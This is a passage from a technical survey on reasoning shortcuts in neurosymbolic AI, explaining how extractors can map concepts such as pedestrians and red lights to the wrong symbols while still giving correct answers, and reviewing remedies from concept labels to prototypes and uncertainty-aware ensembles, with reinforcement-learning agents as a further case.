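The first assumption is also doubtful for real roads, because it fails whenever the graph lacks a concept that drivers respond to. Suppose a driver stops for a cyclist at a green light. The junction rules can derive `stop` only if `pedestrian` or `red_light` is on, so training pushes the extractor to turn one of them on for cyclists. An extractor that used both symbols as intended would score worse.

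Even when these assumptions hold, most rules leave some shortcuts. Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues (2024) measure how tightly the answers constrain the symbols with a score called knowledge complexity. The score is the number of symbol combinations incompatible with an answer, averaged over the answers in the training data. In the driving example, `go` is incompatible with seven of the eight combinations and `stop` with one. If the two answers are equally common, the score is (7 + 1) / 2 = 4.

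Yang and colleagues proved that if the score is below the number of combinations minus one, which is 7 here, some extractor gets every answer right while its error on the concepts is infinite. The proof assumes that the extractor can learn any function from images to concepts. They measure error by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the extractor gives to the intended combination. This average is infinite if *p* is zero for any fraction of the scenes, however small. So the theorem establishes that a shortcut exists, but not that training is likely to find it or that it affects many scenes.

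The score is also a poor measure of how serious the problem is. If 99% of the training scenes had the answer `go`, the score would rise to 6.94, but the seven `stop` combinations would be just as easy to confuse.

The score reaches its maximum only when every answer in the data follows from a single combination. The survey's example is two bits with the rule *y* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, where each of the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 reveals both bits. A rule like this has no shortcuts, but training on answers saves no labelling because recording the answer also records every symbol.

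Restricting the extractor gives more encouraging results. Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth (2023) studied inputs made of *k* independent parts, such as *k* pictures of digits, where the same network processes each part. They require that when all the parts have the same value, the answer determines that value. Adding two digits meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. XOR does not, because two zeros and two ones both give 0, which is why correct answers don't rule out the flipped bits.

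Under this condition, the error on the concepts shrinks to zero as the error on the answers does, but it may shrink only as fast as the *k*th root of the answer error. With two digits, a model that gets 1% of the sums wrong could therefore misread about 10% of the digits, up to a constant factor. The number of examples needed for the guarantee also grows quickly with *k*. Halving the tolerated error on the concepts requires roughly four times as many examples for two digits and 256 times as many for eight.

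The result depends on each digit having its own picture. If the junction symbols could be separated in the same way, so that `pedestrian` depended only on whether somebody was crossing and each light symbol only on its own light, the driving rule would have no shortcuts. Changing any one of the three conditions in the `go` combination changes the answer, so each symbol would have to track its own condition. But isolating the part of a street photograph that shows a pedestrian requires a pedestrian detector, which is what the operator is trying to build.

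### What happened in experiments

Researchers ran into this difficulty before they had a theory of it. SATNet, a 2019 neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples, appeared to solve Sudokus given as pictures of digits. After training on 9,000 puzzles, it solved 63.2% of new ones. Its developers estimated that the best possible result was 74.8%, given their digit recogniser's error rate.

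In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023, first released in 2020) found that SATNet's training code had leaked labels. The code compared the network's output with the correct solution for all 81 cells, including those filled in with pictures at the start, so the network was learning directly which digit each picture showed. When they removed the leak, SATNet solved none of the puzzles, not even the ones it had trained on. Even with the leak, 8 of 10 training runs failed completely. In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) later got the method to work without leaked labels by first training the network on the pictures alone.

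SATNet got both the digits and the answers wrong, so its failure was not a reasoning shortcut. It also had to learn the rules of Sudoku as well as the digits. But its apparent success depended on concept labels that nobody had meant to supply. Even if it had been given the rules, it could not have learned which digit was which from answers of only "valid" or "invalid", because all 9! = 362,880 ways to rearrange the names of the nine digits keep a valid grid valid.

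The 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues tested shortcuts more directly. They used two tasks in which the training data contained every combination of concepts: XOR on three bits, and adding two handwritten digits. They trained each design repeatedly until they had 30 models with nearly perfect answers, then checked how many had learned a shortcut:

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
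|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, all bits processed together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, both digits processed together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each bit or digit processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results match the formula. About 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps give the right sums when the network processes both digits together, but only the intended map does when the same network processes each digit by itself. A map that flips every bit still gives the right answers for two-bit XOR, but not for three-bit XOR, because flipping all three bits changes the answer.

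Separate processing was not enough when the data lacked some combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. This lets a network exchange the even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. The next table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of cases a system finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The table also includes BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with labels for four driving actions and 21 concepts.

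| Task | Design | Score on answers | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

The BDD-OIA result is less extreme but more relevant to an operator. Marconato and colleagues trained a comparison system's extractor directly on the 21 concept labels and then applied the rules to its output. This system scored 60.3 on the concepts but only 64.8 on the actions. The system it was compared with chose actions better despite being worse at recognising what was in the street, so a designer who selected networks by their driving scores would have chosen the one with the worse concept recognition.

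Shortcuts do not explain all of the low concept score. Even direct labels raised it only to 60.3, and many of the labels relevant to turning left were wrong. The theorems also describe systems that fit the answers perfectly, and a score of 71.4 is far from perfect. Still, the errors followed the pattern expected from shortcuts. For some actions, the extractor returned the same combination of concepts for every scene.

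A related problem occurs in systems that reason over an existing knowledge graph. Lauren DeLong and colleagues reported in 2024 that models for drug discovery often reached correct predictions by favouring entities with many links in the graph, rather than by applying the biological rules they were supposed to use. The entities had fixed names, so nothing was attached to the wrong symbol, but the explanations were similarly misleading because a correct prediction did not show that the model had used a sensible chain of links.

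### The ambulance

A shortcut can do no harm for as long as the rules stay the same. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with an ambulance that reuses the car's concept extractor. In an emergency, it may pass a red light as long as nobody is crossing. Suppose that one extractor has `pedestrian` and `red_light` swapped, and that another turns on `red_light` for both people and red lights and never turns on `pedestrian`. Under the ordinary rules, a car with either extractor makes the same decisions as one with the intended concepts. In an emergency, the decisions differ:

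| Scene | Intended concepts | Symbols swapped | `pedestrian` never on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, empty road | go | go | go |
| Red light, empty road | go | stop | go |
| Green light, person crossing | stop | **go** | **go** |
| Red light, person crossing | stop | stop | **go** |

The inference layer always applies the new rule correctly. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has some property, would therefore not reveal either fault. A proof that the ambulance always stops when `pedestrian` is on would be valid for both faulty extractors. With the second, the property would hold trivially because the symbol never comes on.

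### Checking the rules before training

The number of shortcuts depends only on the rules and the concept combinations in the training data, so a designer can look for shortcuts before training. Counting them by hand soon becomes impossible. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, as in BDD-OIA, there are about two million combinations, and the number of possible maps between them has about 13 million digits.

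One tool for this, countrss, is part of rsbench, a collection of benchmark tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024. The tool represents each map α as a table of zeros and ones that shows which learned value each intended value becomes. It then builds a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the tables that keep the answers correct, so counting the solutions counts those maps. An exact count usually takes too long, so countrss uses an approximate counter that comes within a chosen margin of the true number with a chosen probability.

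Marconato and colleagues note that the tool assumes the extractor handles each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. The count therefore leaves out shortcuts in which a learned symbol depends on several intended concepts, and these make up most of the 823,542 shortcuts in the driving example. If a network processes whole images, a low count doesn't show that it has few shortcuts.

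The other approach is to prove that no shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this with answer set programming, in which a programmer writes constraints and a solver finds every solution that satisfies them. The paper's program first checks that the intended assignment of concepts satisfies the rules. It then forbids that assignment and searches for another. If the solver finds none, the intended assignment is the only one that satisfies the rules.

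They also considered a simpler test, checking whether any swap of two concepts keeps all the answers correct. If one does, there is a shortcut, but finding no such swap doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rules are that the second is one more than the first and the third is one more than the second, counting 0 as one more than 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 does not.

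The full search can be slow in principle. Anyone can quickly check a shortcut once they have it, but ruling out every possible shortcut is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for all sets of rules. Counting them all is #P-complete, which is generally thought to be harder still. In practice, the search took less than a second on each of eight rsbench tasks, although it stopped after finding 10,000 assignments:

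| Task | Items to identify | Shortcuts, any assignment | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (simple rendered objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (abstract figures) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (dashcam images) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
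| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving scenes) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The last column, like the main results Takemura and colleagues prove, depends on the assumption that the network never gives two different items the same name. A trained network may not satisfy this assumption. For example, the training data for MNIST-Half consists of four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. With one-to-one names, only the intended assignment works. But a network could also read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which turns the last two sums into 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. A certificate of no shortcuts would be misleading here unless something prevented the network from merging digits. The program can also search without the one-to-one restriction, and an operator should run it that way.

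The figures for the last four tasks should also be read with caution, because Takemura and colleagues replaced each task's training data with two to eight artificial examples and simplified the Kandinsky task. Adding examples can rule out shortcuts but can't create new ones. A result of zero would therefore have held for the full data, but "at least 10,000" shows only that these few examples allow many shortcuts.

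Even an exact count of the shortcuts does not show how likely training is to end in one. In MNIST-EvenOdd, there are 10¹⁰ ways to assign ten values to ten digits, and only 36 of them, including the intended one, get all the training sums right. Yet all three designs that Marconato and colleagues trained on this task scored 0.3 or less on the concepts.

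## Extra information that narrows the choice, and its cost

When several groundings are consistent with the rules and the correct answers, an operator needs more information to choose between them. This can come from labels, more tasks, more axioms, or constraints on the network. Each rules out some wrong groundings but not all, which is easiest to see in a task with few enough groundings to count by hand.

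### Four digits and two sums

The survey by Marconato and colleagues uses a digit task with two training examples. An image of a 4 and an image of a 5 have the sum 9, and an image of a 3 and an image of a 2 have the sum 5. One network reads each image separately. For the first pair, any two digits with the sum 9 will do, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), which gives 10 possibilities. The second pair has 6. So 10 × 6 = 60 assignments of digits to images fit the sums, and 59 of them are wrong. Extra information reduces the number as follows:

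| Added to the two sums | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| Which digit in each pair is larger | 15 |
| A label for the image of the 4 | 6 |
| The product of each pair | 4 |
| The products, and which digit is larger | 1 |
| Labels for the images of the 4 and the 3 | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Only 4 and 5 have the sum 9 and the product 20, and only 2 and 3 have the sum 5 and the product 6. But neither operation depends on order, so the network can still swap 4 with 5, swap 2 with 3, or do both. Marconato and colleagues overlook these swaps when they write that sums and products together leave only the intended assignment. Specifying which digit is larger removes the swaps.

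The last row needs no new kind of information. Because the network has to read a 5 the same way wherever it appears, the sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces it to read a 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the 4, the 3 and the 2. A network that processed each pair as a single image could read each pair independently, and 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 combinations of readings would fit the four sums.

### Further tasks and extra axioms

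Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that training one extractor on several tasks amounts to training it on a single task with all their rules combined. The extractor can therefore learn a wrong map only if that map gives the right answers on every task. They tested this with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all scored 0 out of 100 on recognising the digits when they learned from sums alone. They scored from 38 to 78 with products alone, because the 2 appeared only with 0, and the product was 0 whatever digit the extractor took the 2 for. With both, they scored 98 to 100. Sums and products together are enough for these pairs because 0 and 1 each appear in two of them, so swapping the digits to fit one pair gives wrong answers for another.

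The operator has to find a task that separates the confused symbols and then collect correct answers for it. At the junction, the ambulance's emergency rule would work, because in an emergency a good driver stops exactly when somebody is crossing. If the records include emergencies with every combination of lights and pedestrians, the 27 maps that fit the ordinary rules fall to 4. All four get `pedestrian` right, and three of them confuse the lights, but only while somebody is crossing. The emergency records work so well because the driver's action in each one is effectively a label for `pedestrian`. They may still be easier to obtain than explicit labels if ambulances already log what their drivers do.

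Adding an axiom requires no new answers, but an expert has to know which one to add. To separate `pedestrian` from `red_light`, the survey suggests an axiom that the red and green lights are never on together. An extractor that turned on `red_light` for a person crossing on green would break this axiom, but only if it also recognised the green light. The junction graph already has such an axiom, and the extractor can still swap the two concepts because it can misread `green_light` as well. If the operator has a trusted detector for green lights, 4 of the 27 maps remain. Three of those misread `pedestrian` when the light is red, which is when the ambulance relies on it.

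New axioms cannot be added to some graphs. For example, adding a constraint to the rules of addition would change what addition means. The survey lists no evaluation of added axioms on any of the four groups of benchmarks it covers, so their practical effect is unknown.

### Constraints that need no labels

Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, which must rebuild the input image from the extractor's symbols and a separate vector for style, such as handwriting. If the extractor reads both 2s and 4s as 2, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right digit. The reconstruction penalty therefore removes maps that merge different combinations of concepts, but keeps maps that only exchange them. For the driving rule with seven `stop` combinations, it leaves 7! = 5,040 of the 823,543 maps. At the junction it leaves 3! = 6 of the 27, including the one that swaps `pedestrian` and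 `red_light`.

This result depends on the style vector holding no information about the concepts. If the vector recorded which digit was in the picture, the decoder could ignore the symbols. Street photographs are harder to reconstruct because a few truth values capture very little of how a whole scene looks. According to the survey, reconstruction would need extra information there, such as boxes or outlines around the objects, which someone would also have to supply.

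Two less demanding methods also discourage merging. Contrastive learning trains the extractor to assign the same symbols to altered copies of one image and different symbols to different images. An entropy penalty trains the extractor to use all values about equally often across many images, which discourages it from using a few symbols for everything. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a pedestrian is present, this penalty reaches zero only if the concept applies to half of the images, but on most roads pedestrians are present far less often. Neither method has been proven to reduce the number of shortcuts.

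Preventing merges is useful even when the names are swapped, because a person can compare the symbols with a few labelled images and rename them. Renaming cannot fix an extractor that turns on `red_light` for both people and red lights, because its symbols do not distinguish the two.

Restricting the architecture is the most effective of these constraints on digits, where processing each digit separately eliminated shortcuts if the training data included every pair. Marconato and colleagues mention detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN for isolating the objects in a street photograph, but these detectors learned from labelled boxes, and their mistakes carry over. Separate processing also fails to prevent shortcuts on Kandinsky, the benchmark of abstract figures.

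### Labelling the concepts

Concept supervision adds a penalty for each symbol that differs from a person's label. Labelling a combination of concepts rules out every map that assigns it different symbols. Under the driving rule, labelling *n* of the seven `stop` combinations leaves 7^(7 − *n*) maps. Labelling six still leaves seven maps, because the extractor can map the last combination to any of the seven. People have to label all seven to leave only the intended map.

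With *k* yes-or-no concepts, there can be up to 2ᵏ combinations to label. The dashcam dataset BDD-OIA allows about two million combinations but has only about 16,000 training images. Many combinations never occur on a road, but the images are unlikely to include all those that do. Needing to label every combination is a worst case, however, because a network that has learned to recognise people at red lights will often recognise them at green lights too. Neither the labels nor the rules require it to do so, but processing each object separately would.

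The axioms are redundant for grounding if people have labelled every combination, because the labels alone then rule out every map but the intended one. The operator has specified `pedestrian` by examples, as in training a probe, and the graph supplies the name and the conclusions that follow from it. The earlier problem with zebra crossings returns if the labelled examples lack variety, and annotators can label only what they can see.

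Partial labelling saves work by leaving the rest to the rules, as in the digit task. MNIST-EvenOdd, the addition task whose training data never mixes even and odd digits, should suit it well. A label for 4 fixes 6 and 8 through the sums, and these fix 0 and 2. A label for 9 does the same for the odd digits. So labels for 4 and 9 leave no shortcuts in principle. The table shows how well the three designs recognised the digits when the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues added this and other information, on a scale from 0 to 100:

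| Added information | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Labels alone barely helped, even though they left only one correct solution. Training evidently settled on imperfect solutions and needed the entropy penalty to move away from them. The semantic loss did worst with all three additions, probably because its separate answering network can get the sums right without good symbols. So an operator can't rely on a shortcut count of zero to predict what a network will learn.

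On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog with labels for all 21 concepts on every training image, about 336,000 labels in total:

| Added information | Score on actions | Score on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The labels helped considerably, but a score of about 60 is low for so much work. Results were worst for turning left. In many images where the car could turn left, the labels marked the relevant concepts as absent, so the extractor learned to report them as absent everywhere. The labels also lowered the action score by about three points.

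### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes make a small number of labels go further. In the method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the network turns each image into a vector, and the prototype of a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. A new image with vector *z* gets the concept *c*, with prototype *m*_*c*, with probability

*p*(*c* | *x*) = exp(−‖*z* − *m*_*c*‖²) / Σ*c*′ exp(−‖*z* − *m*_*c*′‖²)

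The sum covers a set of mutually exclusive concepts. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "somebody is crossing" and 3 to the prototype for "nobody is crossing", then "somebody is crossing" gets a probability of 0.88. When an answer is wrong, the correction depends on these distances as well as on the rules. In one of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's examples, a picture of a dog leads to a correction about seven times as strong for the dog prototype as for the cat prototype. With the semantic loss and an ordinary network, the corrections for all four animals in the example are about equal.

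With one labelled image per digit on MNIST-EvenOdd, the concept score rose from 4 to 96 for DeepProbLog, from 4 to 98 for the semantic loss and from 5 to 95 for Logic Tensor Networks. Ordinary networks pretrained on the same ten images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached only 39 to 55. On Kand-Logic, which asks about patterns of coloured shapes, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 25 to 94. But ordinary pretraining reached 91, so labels alone account for most of that gain. Leaving one concept without a labelled example cut the score from 94 to 65, and leaving two without one cut it to 42.

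*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López and Upreti, 2026) removes the need to design a new training penalty for each task. The method stores combinations of symbols that satisfy the rules, samples from them, favouring those that match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the sampled combination. It matched earlier prototype networks on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and a Sudoku task, again with one labelled example per concept.

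Prototypes helped much less with real driving. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 BDD-OIA images with all 21 concepts, and DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 8 to 16. The standard deviations were 13 and 15, so the improvement is uncertain. These scores aren't directly comparable with Marconato and colleagues' results, where the same design scored 39.4 without labels. The extractor did merge far fewer combinations of concepts, and a measure of this merging fell from 82% to 35%. In a further test, Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave ordinary DeepProbLog a separate network for each concept and the same labelled images. Its concept score dropped sharply as they added images without concept labels, whereas the prototype version's score did not.

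Their theory helps explain the gap between digits and street scenes. They prove that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every image in which the concept occurs. The proof assumes that the network places all images of one concept nearest to the same prototype. Handwritten digits form such groups easily. Street scenes might group by road, weather or time of day, and the network cannot learn from one labelled pedestrian which of these groupings to ignore. The proof therefore assumes much of what an operator would want the method to achieve.

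### Letting another model do the labelling

A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, can supply labels without a human annotator. The operator writes a description of each concept, and the model scores how well each image matches the description, draws a box around anything that fits it, or answers a question such as "Is somebody crossing?" Another network then learns from these labels as if people had written them.

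Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such labels with those of human experts. They tested CLIP, Grounding DINO, which draws boxes, and LLaVA, which answers questions. Each cell gives precision, the share of the model's detections that were right, followed by recall, the share of true cases it found:

| Images | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
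|---|---|---|---|
| Simple coloured 3D shapes | 32%, 30% | 18%, 64% | 13%, 13% |
| Celebrity faces | 58%, 65% | 56%, 54% | 69%, 67% |
| Birds | 53%, 58% | 97%, 90% | 92%, 66% |

The models did worst on the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suspect that the training data included few computer-generated images like these, since it surely covered the colours and shapes. An operator whose cameras or simulator produce unusual images should expect similar trouble, even with everyday concepts.

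Models trained on poor labels sometimes still gave accurate answers. Debole and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute an answer from them with a learned linear formula. On the 3D shapes, where the task was to say whether a red pill was present, one model trained on CLIP's scores reached 96 out of 100 on the task but only 31 on a measure of concept accuracy. With expert labels, it was 99 on both. Concepts can also carry information that their names don't suggest. When the task was to predict a celebrity's recorded sex from 39 other features, a test for such hidden information gave 99% for a system with LLaVA's labels and 41% for one with expert labels.

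These error rates are probably too pessimistic for current models, because the three models tested were small by today's standards. Debole and colleagues note that larger ones might label better at a higher cost. A small amount of human work also helps. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model with expert labels for as little as 1% of the images, and spreads those labels to images that the model represents similarly. This method predicts concepts more accurately than the model's labels alone, and its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

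For common concepts, this may offer the best trade-off among the remedies. A vision-language model has been trained on images of people crossing roads in far more settings than any one operator's cameras record, so it is less likely to confuse pedestrians with people on zebra crossings. But the operator now depends on another learned link between a word and a kind of image. If the model misses people in wheelchairs, the extractor will learn to miss them too, and correct driving decisions at red lights won't reveal the error. Finding it requires human labels, including for cases the operator might not think to check.

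### Reporting the ambiguity

Another option is to accept that some symbols are ambiguous and have the system show which ones. Ordinary extractors don't do this. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that these extractors assign high confidence to wrongly attached concepts. A calibrated extractor would be right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

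Their method, bears, trains several extractors to give correct answers while rewarding them for disagreeing about the symbols, then averages their outputs. It does this without needing labels for the symbols. Suppose one extractor turns on `red_light` for both people and red lights, and another turns on `pedestrian` for both. When a person or a red light is present, the average gives `red_light` and `pedestrian` a probability of 0.5 each, but gives `stop` a probability of 1 because both extractors' outputs imply it. Both extractors also recognize green lights correctly, so the system stays confident about `green_light` and is uncertain only about the ambiguous symbols.

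In experiments with three neuro-symbolic designs on four datasets, including one for a driving task, bears produced better calibrated concepts than other methods of estimating uncertainty. The survey reports that five to ten extractors are enough in practice, though training that many takes more computation.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use a single extractor that fills in the symbols step by step. It starts with every symbol hidden and reveals some at a time, and the ones already revealed influence the rest. At the junction, it might turn `red_light` off first and then turn `pedestrian` on, or the reverse. It can therefore stay undecided between the two, unlike an extractor that treats the symbols as independent. The method was well calibrated on both artificial tasks and rule-based driving. According to the survey, it matches or improves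 on bears in calibration and in recognising concepts in unfamiliar data.

Knowing that `pedestrian` is ambiguous does not make the symbol usable. An ambulance that stopped whenever the symbol was uncertain would protect people in the road. But with the two extractors above, the symbol is just as uncertain at an empty red light, so the ambulance would wait there too and gain nothing from its emergency rule.

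The uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to label. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues used it to select the most uncertain concepts for labelling, which improved the concepts with fewer labels than using an ordinary extractor's confidence. An operator can spend the annotation budget on `pedestrian` and `red_light` rather than `green_light`.

Agreement among the extractors is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the task has no shortcuts, extractors that answer perfectly must agree about the training images. But extractors can also agree because they all learned the same wrong concept, such as a person on a zebra crossing.

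## Attaching the graph to an agent that acts

Most of the systems described so far label a fixed collection of images. An agent that acts also influences which images come next, since a car that brakes records different images from one that drives on. Designers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. Reward then takes the place of correct answers. It is easy to record but provides only indirect evidence of what `pedestrian` is attached to.

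A designer can write the agent's grounding map by hand. Otherwise the agent has to learn it from reward, labelled experience, or a language model's description of each concept.

### Grounding written by hand

Vijay, Ganesh and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization to Novel Objects Using Prior Relational Knowledge*, gave an agent a knowledge graph for a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent pushes balls into matching buckets. Every occupied cell of the 10-by-10 grid holds a character, and the graph has one node for each character, so the grounding map is a simple lookup. The edges have numerical codes: 1 from the agent to every ball, 2 from each ball to its correct bucket, and 0 from the agent to walls and buckets, which it can't enter. The researchers intended the first two to mean "pushes" and "fills", but the network had to learn from reward how to act on each code.

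After training, the researchers introduced balls and buckets with new letters and connected them with the familiar codes. The agent solved more than 80% of the new mazes, while a comparable network without the graph failed completely. The researchers also edited the graphs of trained agents. When they swapped the codes for balls and buckets, the agent tried to push the bucket into the ball. In Pacman, they gave the edge between ghosts and the player the code normally used for coins. The player stopped avoiding ghosts, and the average score fell from 1,169 to −78. The agents' behavior after these edits is evidence, separate from reward, that they had learned what the edges were meant to convey. The nodes needed no such test because the game supplied their letters.

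*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the grounding in advance, but its agent is a language model. An ontology schema lists the allowed types, relations and observable attributes, and a separate function turns each observation into statements in that vocabulary. In the main test, the agent has to repair a hidden fault in a simulated factory based on the game Factorio. The simulator provides the kind, position and readings of each machine, so the agent doesn't have to recognise anything from pixels.

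The language model first reads old maintenance logs and proposes general rules, for example that replacing a machine fixes a mismatch between its planned and actual product. During a repair, the model proposes an explanation of the fault, and a symbolic verifier checks each condition in the explanation against the current readings. The verifier refutes the explanation if any condition is false, confirms it if all are true, and leaves it open if no condition is known to be false but some readings are missing. The agent can inspect machines freely, but it can take an action that depends on an explanation only if the verifier has confirmed that explanation.

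In the largest factories, this agent repaired 90% of faults and averaged 1.6 failed repairs per attempt. The best competitor, which used rules in ordinary language, repaired 65% and averaged 17.8 failed repairs. These scores measure diagnosis, and grounding affects them only indirectly. If the function that translates readings into statements confused two kinds of machine, the verifier would check every proposal against the wrong facts.

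Agents with cameras need a grounding map for pixels. A reward machine, a common way to give an agent a symbolic task, is a small automaton that tracks which steps the agent has completed and rewards it accordingly. The automaton changes state when a symbol such as `pickaxe` becomes true, so it depends on a labelling function, which is another name for a grounding map. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that users have to write this function for every environment and task. They replace the symbols with formulas that apply directly to the observation. This works for observations like position and speed, but nobody can write such a formula for a pedestrian in a photograph.

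### Learning symbols from reward

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) keeps the automaton and has a network learn the labelling function. The agent moves around a grid inspired by Minecraft and observes either its coordinates or a 64-by-64 colour image. It is given the task as an automaton over five symbols, `pickaxe`, `gem`, `door`, `lava` and `empty`, but no information about what any of these look like.

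At each step *t*, the network gives every symbol *s* a probability *g*ₜ(*s*). The automaton can then be in several states at once, each with its own probability. If *q*ₜ is the list of these probabilities, *M*ₛ is the table of moves the automaton makes on symbol *s*, and *R* is the table of rewards for each state, then:

*q*ₜ = Σₛ *g*ₜ(*s*) · *q*ₜ₋₁*M*ₛ, and the predicted reward is *q*ₜ*R*

Suppose the automaton is in its starting state with probability 1, and the network assigns `pickaxe` a probability of 0.7 and `empty` 0.3. The automaton then moves to "has the pickaxe" with probability 0.7 and stays in the starting state with probability 0.3. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards match those the environment gave. This applies DeepProbLog's approach to a sequence of observations instead of a single image.

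When the agent was rewarded only for finishing the task, the network learned too little, because a failed attempt gave it no information about any symbol. Umili and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how many steps of the task remained. Over runs of 10,000 episodes, their agents received almost as much reward as agents with the true labelling function, especially when they saw coordinates. They usually received far more than recurrent networks with no description of the task. The results are all training rewards and don't separately measure how often the network named an object correctly.

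### The gem and the pickaxe

Marconato and colleagues describe a task for this environment that an agent can complete even if its network swaps two labels. The agent must reach the pickaxe and the gem, in either order, before the door, and must never touch lava. Suppose the network labels the pickaxe `gem` and the gem `pickaxe`. When the agent reaches the real pickaxe, the automaton records a gem, and two steps remain. When it then reaches the real gem, the automaton records a pickaxe, and the agent only has to reach the door to finish the task.

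With the correct names, the automaton would also have counted two, one and zero remaining steps. The same is true if the agent collects the gem first, so the predicted rewards are right on every path, and further experience in this task would never reveal the swap. The agent also acts correctly. After it collects the pickaxe, the automaton is in the state "has the gem", and the policy learns to go to the gem in this state.

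A new task can reveal the swap if it treats the two objects differently. If an operator asks for the pickaxe first and then the gem, an agent that reuses the network will fetch the gem first. If the task is to reach the gem without touching the pickaxe, the agent will walk to the pickaxe. But a task such as "reach the gem, the pickaxe and the lava" would not reveal the swap. The operator could retrain the network on the new task's rewards, but the agent would have to fail at the task to learn from them.

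Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds all such mistakes for a given task. It counts the ways of reassigning the five symbols that leave the rewards unchanged on every path, including the intended assignment. Each count turns out to be a simple product:

| Task | Assignments that fit | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Visit *a* and *b* | 54 | 2 orders of *a* and *b* × 3³ readings of the unused symbols |
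| Visit *a*, *b* and *c* | 24 | 3! orders × 2² readings of the unused symbols |
| Visit *a*, then *b* | 27 | 3³ readings of the unused symbols |
| Visit *a*, then *b*, and *c* at any time | 4 | 2² readings of the unused symbols |
| Visit *a* and *b*, avoid *c* | 8 | 2 orders × 2² readings of the unused symbols |
| Visit *a* and *b*, avoid *c* and *d* | 8 | 2 orders × 2² readings of *c* and *d* |

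There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible assignments, and Umili and colleagues consider these counts low, but Marconato and colleagues call the number of shortcuts extremely high. They add that the shortcuts do no harm within a single task because they only rename the symbols the task needs and never merge them. The last row is an exception, since the network can read both *c* and *d* as *c*. An agent that merged lava with another hazard would avoid both, which would do no harm unless a later task required it to cross the other hazard.

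### Many tasks, or none

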